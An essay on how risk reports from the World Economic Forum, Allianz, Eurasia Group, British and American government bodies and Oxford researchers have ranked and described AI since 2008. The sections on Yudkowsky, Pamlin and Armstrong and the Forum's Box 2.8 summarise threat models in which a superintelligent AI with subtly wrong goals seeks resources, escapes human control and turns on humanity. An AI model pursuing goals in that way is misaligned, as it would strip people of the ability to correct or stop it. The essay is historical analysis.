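# How global risk outlooks have ranked and described artificial intelligence since 2008

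## How global risk outlooks are made and what counts as catastrophic

A global risk outlook is a report, published every year or every few years, in which an institution lists or ranks dangers to the world, to a country or to business. International bodies, insurers, consultancies, intelligence agencies and governments all publish them. Journalists quote them and planners work from them, and past editions show what people in those institutions feared at the time. Most outlooks now include artificial intelligence (AI). The usual account is that they first treated AI as an economic disruption that would eliminate jobs, and only later as a possible catastrophe.

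Testing that account requires knowing how each outlook compiles its list. A risk may rank second because many people named it, because a panel gave it a high average score, or because two authors put it there.

### Who makes the lists, and how

The best-known opinion survey is the one behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) and its twenty predecessors. The Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, asks people from its network in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society about a fixed list of 33 risks. For the 2026 edition, it drew three rankings from 1,302 responses. For the current year, each respondent picks the one risk most likely to cause a crisis on a global scale, and the Forum ranks the risks by number of picks. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents rate the severity of each risk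 from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the risks by average rating for each period.

The German insurer Allianz (2026) surveys a narrower group: its customers, brokers, underwriters, claims experts and other people who manage risk for companies. In late 2025, 3,338 of them each named up to three risks for the year ahead in an industry they knew well. Allianz ranks each risk by how many respondents chose it and doesn't ask them to rate severity. AI rose from tenth to second in the 2026 list because more people chose it, but they may all have considered it a moderate problem.

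Both surveys gather opinions some months before publication. They do not measure how often harm occurs or what it costs. The Forum collected answers for its January 2026 report between 12 August and 22 September 2025, so an AI incident in October 2025 came too late to affect that ranking. The January 2027 edition is the first that could reflect it.

Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy in New York, ranks risks by the judgement of two people rather than by a vote. Each January its president, Ian Bremmer, and its chairman, Cliff Kupchan, write a list of ten risks for investors, companies and the public. *Top Risks 2025* (Eurasia Group, 2025) describes the list as a forecast of the political risks most likely to play out over the year. Bremmer, quoted by the news site AlterNet, says they rank the items by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether". They also name "red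 herrings", popular fears that they think are overblown, which for 2026 included a US-China conflict (Eurasia Group, 2026). One merit of the format is that a forecast for a single year can be checked afterwards, whereas an average severity of 5.1 out of 7 can't be checked in a comparable way. GZERO Media, the firm's media arm, reviewed the previous list's hits and misses in *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*.

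Intelligence analysts mostly write prose rather than rank risks. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American government, publishes a report called *Global Trends* every four years. *Revisiting the Future* (Burrows and Harris, 2009) explains that the report looks fifteen years ahead and is meant to help incoming decision-makers think beyond immediate concerns. The Council uses scenarios to show how large forces might interact. It called its 2008 edition "more a description of the factors likely to shape events" than a prediction, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *National Intelligence Council Report*. Because *Global Trends* doesn't rank risks, readers can only compare whether each edition mentions AI, how much space it gives the subject and what words it uses. The annual threat assessments that the US intelligence community gives to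 Congress don't rank AI either, and can be compared in the same way.

Some national governments keep a scored register, and this is the most laborious method of the four. The British one is the public version of a classified assessment, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for "risk and resilience practitioners", including businesses and voluntary organisations. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

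1. The department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once officials have set aside highly unlikely extremes. Guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published gives the reason for insisting on one: without it, the assessment might compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another.
2. The department estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once within five years, or within two years if the danger is malicious, such as terrorism. For malicious risks the estimate weighs the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.
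3. The percentage becomes a score from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%).
4. Officials score the harm on seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into one impact score from 1 to 5.
5. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

The assessment places each risk in a cell on a grid, and several risks may share a cell. AI does not appear on the grid. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" among chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, so AI's absence from the grid reflects how it was classified and does not show that the government is unconcerned.

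### What a rank leaves out

Suppose a survey panel rates four dangers for the next two years on a scale from 1 to 7. The organisers then split the broad entry "technology" into "cyber attacks" and "AI", and add a question about the next ten years. These changes can alter the rankings even though nobody on the panel has changed their mind.

| Entry | Two years, before the split | Two years, after the split | Ten years, after the split |
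|---|---|---|---|
| War | 5.6 (1st) | 5.6 (2nd) | 4.8 (4th) |
| Technology | 5.5 (2nd) | – | – |
| Cyber attacks | – | 5.9 (1st) | 5.0 (2nd) |
| AI | – | 5.1 (3rd) | 5.1 (1st) |
| Storms | 4.1 (3rd) | 4.1 (4th) | 4.9 (3rd) |
| Debt | 4.0 (4th) | 4.0 (5th) | 3.9 (5th) |

Before the split, war ranks first, technology second and storms third. War leads technology by 0.1 points, and technology leads storms by 1.4 points. Replacing a few panel members could swap the top two, but second and third would change places only if opinion really changed.

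The panel had rated cyber attacks at 5.9 and AI at 5.1 all along, so the combined technology category averaged 5.5. When the questionnaire lists the two separately, cyber attacks move to first place, AI enters at third and every other risk drops one place. A headline saying "AI enters the top three" would be true, but only the questionnaire has changed, not the panel's opinions.

AI has the same score over ten years as over two, but it moves from third place to first because the panel expects war and cyber attacks to ease. Comparing only the ranks would wrongly suggest that AI's score rises.

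In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum ranked AI eighth for the current year, 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, all from one survey. The eighth place came from 4% of respondents, or about fifty people. The gap between 30th and fifth is harder to interpret because, although the question concerned severity alone, some respondents were presumably also judging whether serious harm would arrive by 2028. The Forum sometimes reports scores alongside ranks, as when it noted in the same edition that environmental risks had fallen in both absolute severity and rank in the two-year outlook.

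In Allianz's 2026 ranking, cyber incidents came first and AI second, ten percentage points apart. Allianz calculates yearly rises and falls from positions, not percentages, and cautions that its categories have changed over time. The World Economic Forum renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" to "Cyber insecurity" for 2026, but maintained that the underlying concept of each risk had stayed broadly the same. Even if that is so, the new wording may affect how respondents answer.

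### What counts as catastrophic

Researchers who study the largest dangers use "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a world scale. This definition comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, who acknowledge that it has no sharp boundary. They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and they deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), who reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, restated the threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", leaving out the vague range.

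An existential risk is an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic apply the term to anything that threatens to extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. An outcome can therefore be existential even if everybody survives. Existential risks differ from other global catastrophic risks because their damage is permanent. Humanity recovered from the Black Death and the two world wars, which Bostrom and Cirkovic list as global catastrophes, but it could not recover from an existential disaster and apply the lessons afterward.

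Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) used different thresholds in their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, which asked about events that kill at least a million people, events that kill at least a billion, and human extinction. Their lowest threshold is a tenth of the 10 million deaths that the book treats as clearly catastrophic, although the two works appeared in the same month and share an author.

The UK Government sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic", the top impact level in its risk register. The 2023 edition defined it as more than 1,000 deaths or an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds, and the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) kept those figures. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic on the British scale but fall well short of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold. Because the British scale has no higher level, a disaster with 2,000 deaths and the extinction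 of humanity would both score 5 on fatalities alone.

The World Economic Forum sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophe. Its 2026 definition of a global risk is the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The Forum also asks respondents for their general outlook on the world, and 19% chose the most pessimistic answer, "Stormy: global catastrophic risks looming", for the next ten years. The Forum's list of definitions has no entry for "catastrophic", so the answers don't show how many deaths those respondents had in mind.

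Several of these methods also screen out the most extreme harms before anyone considers AI. Bremmer and Kupchan weigh imminence and look one year ahead, British officials set aside highly unlikely extremes, and Allianz asks about risks to companies. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% could work on any of these lists and have little reason to mention that estimate. The absence of catastrophe from a one-year business survey is therefore weak evidence of what its makers believe, though its absence from a fifteen-year forecast is stronger evidence.

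### Four framings and three dates

Framing, in what follows, means the kind of harm that a text attributes to AI. Four kinds cover most of the record:

- Economic disruption, in which AI displaces workers or upsets markets. The World Economic Forum put labour markets first in 2026 when it listed where new technologies create risks.
- Misuse and security, in which people use AI to do harm. The UK Government gives the example of attackers who automate cyber attacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people attempt them.
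- Business liability, in which a company's own use of AI costs it money, customers or a lawsuit. Allianz found that respondents expect AI risks to intensify as firms build the technology into their core operations.
- Catastrophe, in which AI causes death or lasting ruin on a world scale, often through loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely it was that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill at least a million people before 2100.

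These labels describe passages better than whole reports, since three of them can easily apply within one chapter. Some passages fit none of them very well. For example, "AI eats its users", Eurasia Group's entry for 2026, is about companies whose products erode people's ability to think and to deal with one another, and it explicitly sets "superhuman machines" aside as a near-term threat.

Three dates matter in every series: when AI first appears, when it first has its own entry, and when it is first described in catastrophic terms. A description counts as catastrophic only if it connects AI with death or permanent ruin on a world scale, whether or not it uses the word "catastrophic". Calling AI "disruptive" or "serious" is not enough. The dates may not fall in that order. The World Economic Forum printed economic and catastrophic descriptions of AI side by side in 2015, nine years before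 AI had its own line in the Forum's survey.

### Why begin in 2008

The series began in different years. The Forum's report was in its third edition in 2008, and Allianz began its survey in 2012. Three quite different groups recorded their concerns between July and November 2008. In July, Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. In August, the British government published its first public risk register. According to the announcement that beSpacific reproduced, the register was meant to make people more aware of the risks the country faced and get them thinking about their own preparedness. On 20 November, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, released *Global Trends 2025* (ODNI, 2008).

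In 2008, AI systems could do only narrow tasks. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and driverless cars had finished a mock city course in November 2007, but no program could hold a wide-ranging conversation, write working software from a plain description or reliably name the objects in a photograph. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore presented their book's chapter on AI as an analysis of a hypothetical risk that would arise "if and when certain possible technological developments take place".

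## Reports by researchers on catastrophic risk

By the summer of 2008, a small group of academics had estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction before the end of the century. They were not writing for investors or ministers.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom passed around an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, held from 17 to 20 July 2008. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, with a separate estimate for each of the three death tolls in the table below. They published the median answers but did not report how many people replied, although an appendix plots the individual answers as dots.

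| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
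| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Molecular nanotechnology here means hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. For extinction from any cause, the median was 19%.

By these medians, only nanotechnology accidents were less likely than AI to kill a million people, yet AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. AI was a sixth as likely as a natural pandemic to kill a million people but a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone else too.

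Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. They also warned of unpacking bias, which leads people to give a danger more weight when a questionnaire divides it into named parts, and of the availability heuristic, which makes whatever comes easily to mind seem more likely. They did not warn about selection or anchoring, which probably also affected the results. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophe presumably worry about it more than colleagues who stay at home, and someone who has just written "10%" for a million deaths may well adjust from that number when answering the next question.

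The list of dangers also left out climate change and asteroids, which respondents wrote in themselves. Respondents disagreed sharply about what governments should do about AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted no funding for them, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the astronomer Martin Rees expected individuals who misused biology or computing to cause trouble within ten to twenty years. He expected superintelligent machines only in the later decades of the century, and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

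Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made the full case in a chapter. The editors grouped it with risks from unintended consequences rather than hostile acts, which fits the argument because it does not depend on malice by the machine or its user.

Yudkowsky (2008) begins *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* by warning against overconfidence. In a draft circulated for comment, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He argues that they picture an AI as a kind of person, with human motives such as pride or gratitude, though a designed mind need not have any of them.

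Yudkowsky then distinguishes two ways a well-meaning project could go wrong. In a philosophical failure, the builders give the machine a bad goal and it achieves that goal. In a technical failure, the goal may be fine, but the machine has learned something other than what its builders think they taught it. His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines on signs of human happiness, such as smiling faces. Yudkowsky objects that a powerful system trained that way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

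Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, replied that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of pursuing them, a separation Yudkowsky also made. The dispute was about whether one design was a fair cautionary example, and it did not settle how anyone could check what a trained system had learned.

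Speed turns such a mistake into a catastrophe. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own intelligence, then use that gain to improve itself further. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses Good's term for this, an "intelligence explosion". If it happens quickly, people get only one chance to set the AI's goals, so the safety work has to come first. If it happens slowly or not at all, they can correct errors along the way, which removes much of the danger. Nobody in 2008 could test which was right. The chapter's title also mentions a positive factor because a superintelligent AI with suitable goals could help with the other dangers in the book.

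### Twelve risks with "infinite impact"

Seven years later, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) drew on these ideas in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report that set AI beside other global dangers and gave each a probability where it could. The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012, published it. The report defined an infinite impact as one in which all human life ends, or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. It also used a lower level, the "infinite threshold", for a shock that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact.

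Dennis Pamlin worked for the foundation and Stuart Armstrong for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, and Pamlin wrote and edited the rest. Seth Baum, who had reviewed the 2008 book, helped with the method for choosing the risks. They searched academic literature for dangers whose estimated effects could be infinite, dropped those that nobody could do anything about, and compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations. In January 2014 they presented the list at two workshops, one at the Oxford institute and one at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re, where participants added global system collapse and removed nothing.

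To explain why they included AI, Pamlin and Armstrong first argued that an AI with human-level skills could learn a profession and then be copied at will, replacing most human labour. If some of these systems became good at computer research, they might improve themselves rapidly. The systems would probably seek more intelligence and resources, since both help with almost any goal. Unless their goals specified human survival and human values in exhaustive detail, they would have no reason to leave room for people. Pamlin and Armstrong thought this made extinction more likely than a lesser disaster, because an AI would turn on humanity only if it expected to win.

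The February 2015 report also described a milder course. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, many AIs of differing ability would coexist, and the dangers would be economic dislocation and AI-enabled warfare. The chapter therefore covered both mass unemployment and human extinction in a single argument, with the economic harm coming earlier.

Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI a 0–10% probability over the next hundred years, both of crossing the threshold and of having an infinite impact. AI was the only one of the twelve risks to be given a range instead of a single figure. These numbers look odd next to the medians from 2008.

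| Danger | Extinction by 2100, Sandberg and Bostrom | Infinite impact within 100 years, Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% |
| Nanotechnology (weapons only in 2008) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% |

Every figure except the one for AI is at least 200 times lower in the second column, even though infinite impact is a broader category than extinction. This is partly because Pamlin and Armstrong took an all-or-nothing view of AI. They expected some people to survive most nuclear wars and pandemics and rebuild, so their final estimates for those risks are far lower than their threshold estimates. They expected no such recovery from a hostile superintelligence.

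Pamlin and Armstrong's endnote for AI lists two sources: the 2008 Oxford survey, and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel together with its readers' comments. Their AI estimate therefore largely repeats the survey's, with a wide margin on either side of its median. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because they rely on some of the same guesses. The survey is also listed as a source for synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown dangers, though Pamlin and Armstrong had other studies to compare it with for the first two.

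### Do the numbers mean anything?

Critics of such estimates rightly point out that no AI has ever caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have no past frequency to work from, and that a forecaster who says "5% by 2100" will not be proved right or wrong in time to build a track record. They are also right that the estimates come from a self-selected group.

Pamlin and Armstrong called AI the global risk about which least is known. They described the available figures as "guesstimates by interested experts" and wrote that the only estimates came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for the subject. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can calculate the risk from large amounts of good data. Pamlin and Armstrong published a figure for AI anyway because they suspected that the absence of numbers was one reason so few people took the largest risks seriously. A rough estimate would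 give others something to correct, and they hoped to replace it using structured interviews with experts, simulations and fault trees (diagrams that break a disaster down into the failures it would require).

Self-selection can also bias estimates in either direction. Most of the people at the Oxford conference studied other subjects, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons or disease, so the AI median was not simply AI specialists voting for their own topic. Pamlin and Armstrong also pointed out that people who build AI have a motive to play down its dangers. A survey of developers alone would therefore have been biased toward low estimates.

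Rees argued in his foreword that, as with insurance, multiplying probability by consequences shows that some remote dangers deserve more attention than they get. Pamlin and Armstrong used a century as their period for a related reason. Something with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a hundred years, so a risk that looks negligible in an annual plan may not be negligible over the century. Their upper figure of 10% over a century is equivalent to roughly a one in 950 chance each year if the risk is spread evenly, although AI risk surely is not spread evenly.

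These replies are a decent argument for studying the danger, but they give much less support to the estimate itself. The range starts at zero, so it is compatible with there being no risk. Its upper end is 2,000 times the figure for nuclear war, even though its compilers considered the evidence for it weak. The two reports are best read as a record of what one research community believed and was willing to publish.

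### Who was in the group

That community was small, and its institutes shared people and money. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty and to the James Martin 21st Century School, which the technology writer James Martin had endowed. Bostrom thanked Martin and another backer, Lou Salkind, in the 2008 book. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, with early funding from Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which started in the Boston area in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark as its president. Elon Musk gave that institute $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, a month before the twelve-risks report came out.

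Larger philanthropies took an interest at about the same time. The charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that it began looking at global catastrophic risks because the stakes were high and the topic seemed neglected. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, could list only seven organisations that worked explicitly on such risks in general, among them the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, Yudkowsky's institute and the Global Challenges Foundation. The Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third during 2016, and by then technical AI safety and AI strategy were two of its four core research areas.

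The literature was also small. In 2011, Baum's institute compiled a bibliography of general work on global catastrophic risk with 115 entries, and an update for the twelve-risks report brought it to 178. The compilers noticed that researchers who studied AI and other new technologies used the term "existential risk" heavily, while those who studied environmental dangers hardly used it. The term is therefore a fairly good sign of who influenced a text. The World Economic Forum's 2015 report also described AI in catastrophic terms, and researchers in the field later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

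This group cared so much about the survey's last column, the chance of extinction, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018) compares a disaster that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If people survive for only another 10,000 years at their present numbers, at least 2,000 billion lives lie ahead, and only the second disaster prevents all of them. By this reasoning, going from 99% to everybody is a greater loss than going from no deaths to 99%, although the latter feels greater. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will rank a 5% chance of extinction far above a 60% chance of a pandemic that kills a million.

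### From superintelligence to military command

The foundation's later reports placed AI differently than Pamlin and Armstrong had. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), from the Oxford institute and the Global Priorities Project, began a new series with *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. They sorted dangers partly by their likelihood within five years. They identified pandemics and nuclear war as the near-term threats, and ScienceAlert, a science news site, reported that they put AI among the grave risks that were less likely to strike so soon. They also used milder wording, writing in a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge that AI could cause "massive disruption" in the longer run, a phrase that on its own hardly suggests extinction.

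The 2017 edition of the Global Challenges Foundation's report closed with three articles by scientists, including one on AI research, according to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017). The 2018 edition had one chapter on the risk from AI and another on how to govern it. The foundation classed AI as an emerging risk that "might not seem like an immediate source of concern". It offered the report as a complement to the World Economic Forum's, which recorded how leaders perceived risks, because it wanted to examine the risks themselves. Eight of the 21 contributors came from the Oxford, Cambridge and Future of Life institutes.

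The foundation published its latest edition on 15 December 2025. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) shortens the list to five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and "AI in military decision-making". The list no longer includes supervolcanoes or natural pandemics, and AI remains as a much narrower topic. In *Forward*, Jens Orback, an adviser to the foundation, still counts all five among the most threatening risks to human life on Earth.

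Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, wrote the chapter *AI in military decision-making*. It focuses on decision support systems, programs that analyse battlefield data and suggest what commanders should do. She argues that armies adopt these programs to reduce uncertainty but introduce new uncertainty, because an enemy can feed them false data and they may fail in situations unlike those in their training. The gravest case is nuclear command, where AI in early warning and missile defence could leave so little time for a decision that leaders feel pressed to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Garcia gives no probability and does not discuss superintelligence.

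The possible outcome is still catastrophic, since it includes nuclear war, but people start that war on bad advice from unreliable machines. She proposes arms control remedies: confidence-building measures, transparency and legal accountability. Between 2015 and 2025, this series moved from the catastrophe framing towards the security framing, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual account.

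A change of authors probably explains much of it. None of the seven contributors the foundation names for the 2026 edition comes from the three institutes that supplied so many in 2018, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

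## The World Economic Forum's reports to 2020

The World Economic Forum has published its *Global Risks Report* each January since 2006 for investors and ministers, an audience the Oxford researchers did not address. The tenth edition, in January 2015, described AI on a single page as a possible catastrophe and a possible cause of permanent unemployment. In the first nine editions, the Forum had mostly worried about other technologies.

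### Nanotechnology before AI

The Forum built its first report around scenarios rather than rankings. In *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (2017), Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck of the Forum recalled one in which the "elimination of privacy reduces social cohesion". The Forum had classed this scenario as a worst case and put its likelihood below 1%.

The World Economic Forum began ranking global risks in 2007. A table in its *Global Risks 2015* (2015) shows that computer networks featured in the rankings more than any other technology. The breakdown of critical information infrastructure ranked first for likelihood in 2007, and cyber attacks were in the top five in 2012 and 2014.

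The World Economic Forum counted nanotechnology among its core risks in 2008, as it had in earlier years, but the Foresight Institute's *World Economic Forum takes on nanotechnology* notes that it ranked well below most of the others for both severity and likelihood. The risk map in the Forum's *Global Risks 2012* has an entry for the "unintended consequences" of nanotechnology. *Global Risks 2013* changed "unintended" to "unforeseen" and used the same wording for new life science technologies and climate change mitigation.

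The Forum's concerns about nanotechnology in these entries differed from the Oxford respondents' fears. In 2008 it worried that people's growing exposure to nanotechnology would make any incident more severe, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum*. The Foresight Institute, a Californian group that promotes nanotechnology, guessed that the Forum had considered only health and environmental effects and ignored security. The guess was probably right, since the 2012 entry was about whether nanomaterials are toxic. So a futuristic technology could stay on the Forum's list for years without anyone there treating it as a threat to civilisation.

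AI had no entry of its own in any of these editions and never appeared in the annual top fives. In a 2017 review of the Forum's earlier warnings about technology, Davis and Philbeck cited the 2006 scenario on privacy and a 2013 discussion of misinformation, but mentioned AI only in connection with reports from 2015 onward. An earlier edition may have named AI in passing, but the first survey entry to give it as an example was added in 2015.

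### Box 2.8

For the 2015 edition, the Forum chose three subjects for closer study: the use of economic tools in rivalries between states, fast-growing cities in developing countries, and emerging technologies. The technology chapter includes boxes on synthetic biology, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and AI. The AI box, Box 2.8, is titled "Artificial intelligence – rise of the machines" and fills one page.

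The box opens with what AI could do at the time. IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's self-driving car had covered hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads. A machine that could do any human job was still out of reach. It then cites a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and much smarter systems within years or decades after that.

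The World Economic Forum argued that productivity and living standards could rise enormously if people handle this transition well, but that "the consequences could be catastrophic" if they mishandle it. Citing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, it attributed the problem to the goals that people give machines, and dismissed the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and malicious. The inventors of a smarter-than-human system might specify a goal that differs subtly from what they intended. The system might then use all available resources to pursue that goal, and people might be no more able to stop it than chimpanzees are able to stop humans.

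Yudkowsky had made much the same case in 2008. The box doesn't explain why a machine with a slightly wrong goal would want all available resources, which is the step that most needs defending. Instead, an endnote cites *The basic AI drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper argues that resources help with almost any goal, an argument Pamlin and Armstrong also used. The endnote to the word "catastrophic" cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

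The longest paragraph in the box covers the nearer term, and it is more than twice as long as the one on catastrophe. It raises four problems:

- AI may replace human labour in many occupations over the next few decades. Earlier technologies also created new jobs, but this time "structural unemployment may be permanent", because AI could be better than people at the new jobs too.
- Self-driving cars will have to weigh injury to passengers against injury to pedestrians, and the law gives no clear remedy to someone who thinks the car chose wrongly.
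- Several countries are developing weapons that can choose targets and fire without human intervention. It is unclear who would answer for a violation of international law.
- Trading programs can make millions of decisions before anyone notices a fault. One such episode nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. The box dates it to May, although the Reuters story in its own notes is from 1 August.

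All four framings appear on one page: lost jobs, autonomous weapons, a company ruined by its own software, and a machine nobody can stop. The Forum placed human-level AI decades away and treated the other problems as already arriving.

The box mentions neither deaths nor permanent ruin, so on its own it does not strictly meet the test for a catastrophic description, but the chapter's main text does. In that text, the World Economic Forum wrote that some risks from new technologies "could be existential – that is, endangering the future of human life", and referred readers to the boxes on synthetic biology, gene drives and AI. The endnote to that sentence cites a short 2009 essay by Bostrom on superintelligence.

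### How far the warning travelled

The World Economic Forum's description of AI became milder from a box on page 40 of its 65-page 2015 report to the summary, and milder again in the press release, *International Conflict Tops List of Global Risks in 2015* (2015). Few readers reach the box, more see the summary, and more still see newspaper stories based on the press release.

| Part of the 2015 publication | How the Forum described the danger |
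|---|---|
| Box on AI | A mishandled transition "could be catastrophic" |
| Main text of the technology chapter | Some risks "could be existential" |
| Executive summary | "Hard-to-foresee risks", from economic to environmental and societal |
| Press release | "Societal, economic and ethical implications", and possible misuse |
| Survey entry | "Massive and widespread misuse of technologies" |

A journalist working from the press release would have had no reason to connect AI with extinction. This may be part of why people remember the Forum as taking up the subject late.

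Between July and September 2014, 896 people rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on their likelihood within ten years and on their impact. One of the risks was the misuse of technology, with AI listed as an example alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. It ranked below the top ten on both measures. The World Economic Forum plotted its scores on a chart but did not print its exact rank.

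Respondents gave one score to four very different technologies, so their answers do not show that they had considered the argument about superintelligence and rejected it. The entry was also about misuse, whereas the disaster in Box 2.8 happens when well-meaning engineers specify a goal badly. A respondent who agreed with Russell therefore had no obvious place to record that view. Only 16% of respondents gave technology as their area of expertise, compared with 41% who gave economics.

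### How the argument got in

The Oxford Martin School's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) confirms that the school was one of three academic advisers to the 2015 edition. The others were the National University of Singapore and the Wharton School's risk centre in Pennsylvania. The Oxford school, formerly the James Martin 21st Century School, housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the argument may well have reached the Forum through it. The timing loosely fits, since Wharton was already a partner when the Forum published *Global Risks 2007* (2007) and *Global Risks 2009* (2009), and Oxford was not.

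An adviser's name on a title page is weak evidence, though, since the school covered many subjects besides AI. The acknowledgements are more informative because they credit Box 2.8 to Stuart Russell and Bernhard Petermeier, who worked for the Forum. The box introduces Russell as an outside authority, "a co-author of the world's leading AI textbook", although he had helped to write it. Readers could learn this only from the acknowledgements, more than twenty pages later. The Forum's risks team had also interviewed Russell on 12 November 2014. It cited the interview to support the point that countries took 60 years to agree on biological weapons and 80 years on chemical ones, so talks about new threats could hardly start too early.

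Oxford's influence is easier to see elsewhere in the same list. Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 survey with Bostrom, sat on the report's advisory board and contributed the box on synthetic biology. The Forum also interviewed Martin Rees, who had written the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Milan Ćirković, who had co-edited it. Jaan Tallinn belonged to the Forum's council on risk and resilience. They were a small minority among dozens of contributors, including Ian Bremmer of Eurasia Group, but they were well placed to influence a chapter on new technologies.

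The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed the report as reinforcing "the message of CSER advisors Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell". Bostrom had written or co-written two of the three sources for the passage on catastrophe, including the survey of AI scientists cited in the box. The third, by Omohundro, belonged to the same literature.

Another possible origin is work on how to govern nanotechnology. Maynard (2015), in *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies*, connected the chapter with more than a decade of this work, in which specialists had asked how to regulate something before anyone knows what it will do. Maynard saw their insights spreading to synthetic biology, geoengineering and AI. Much of the chapter fits this description. The Forum asked who should regulate, at what stage and in which country, and it noted that regulators had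 long imposed tight rules on airliner autopilots but had no satisfactory policies for drones. In this tradition, AI is one new technology among many, and the main fear is of side effects.

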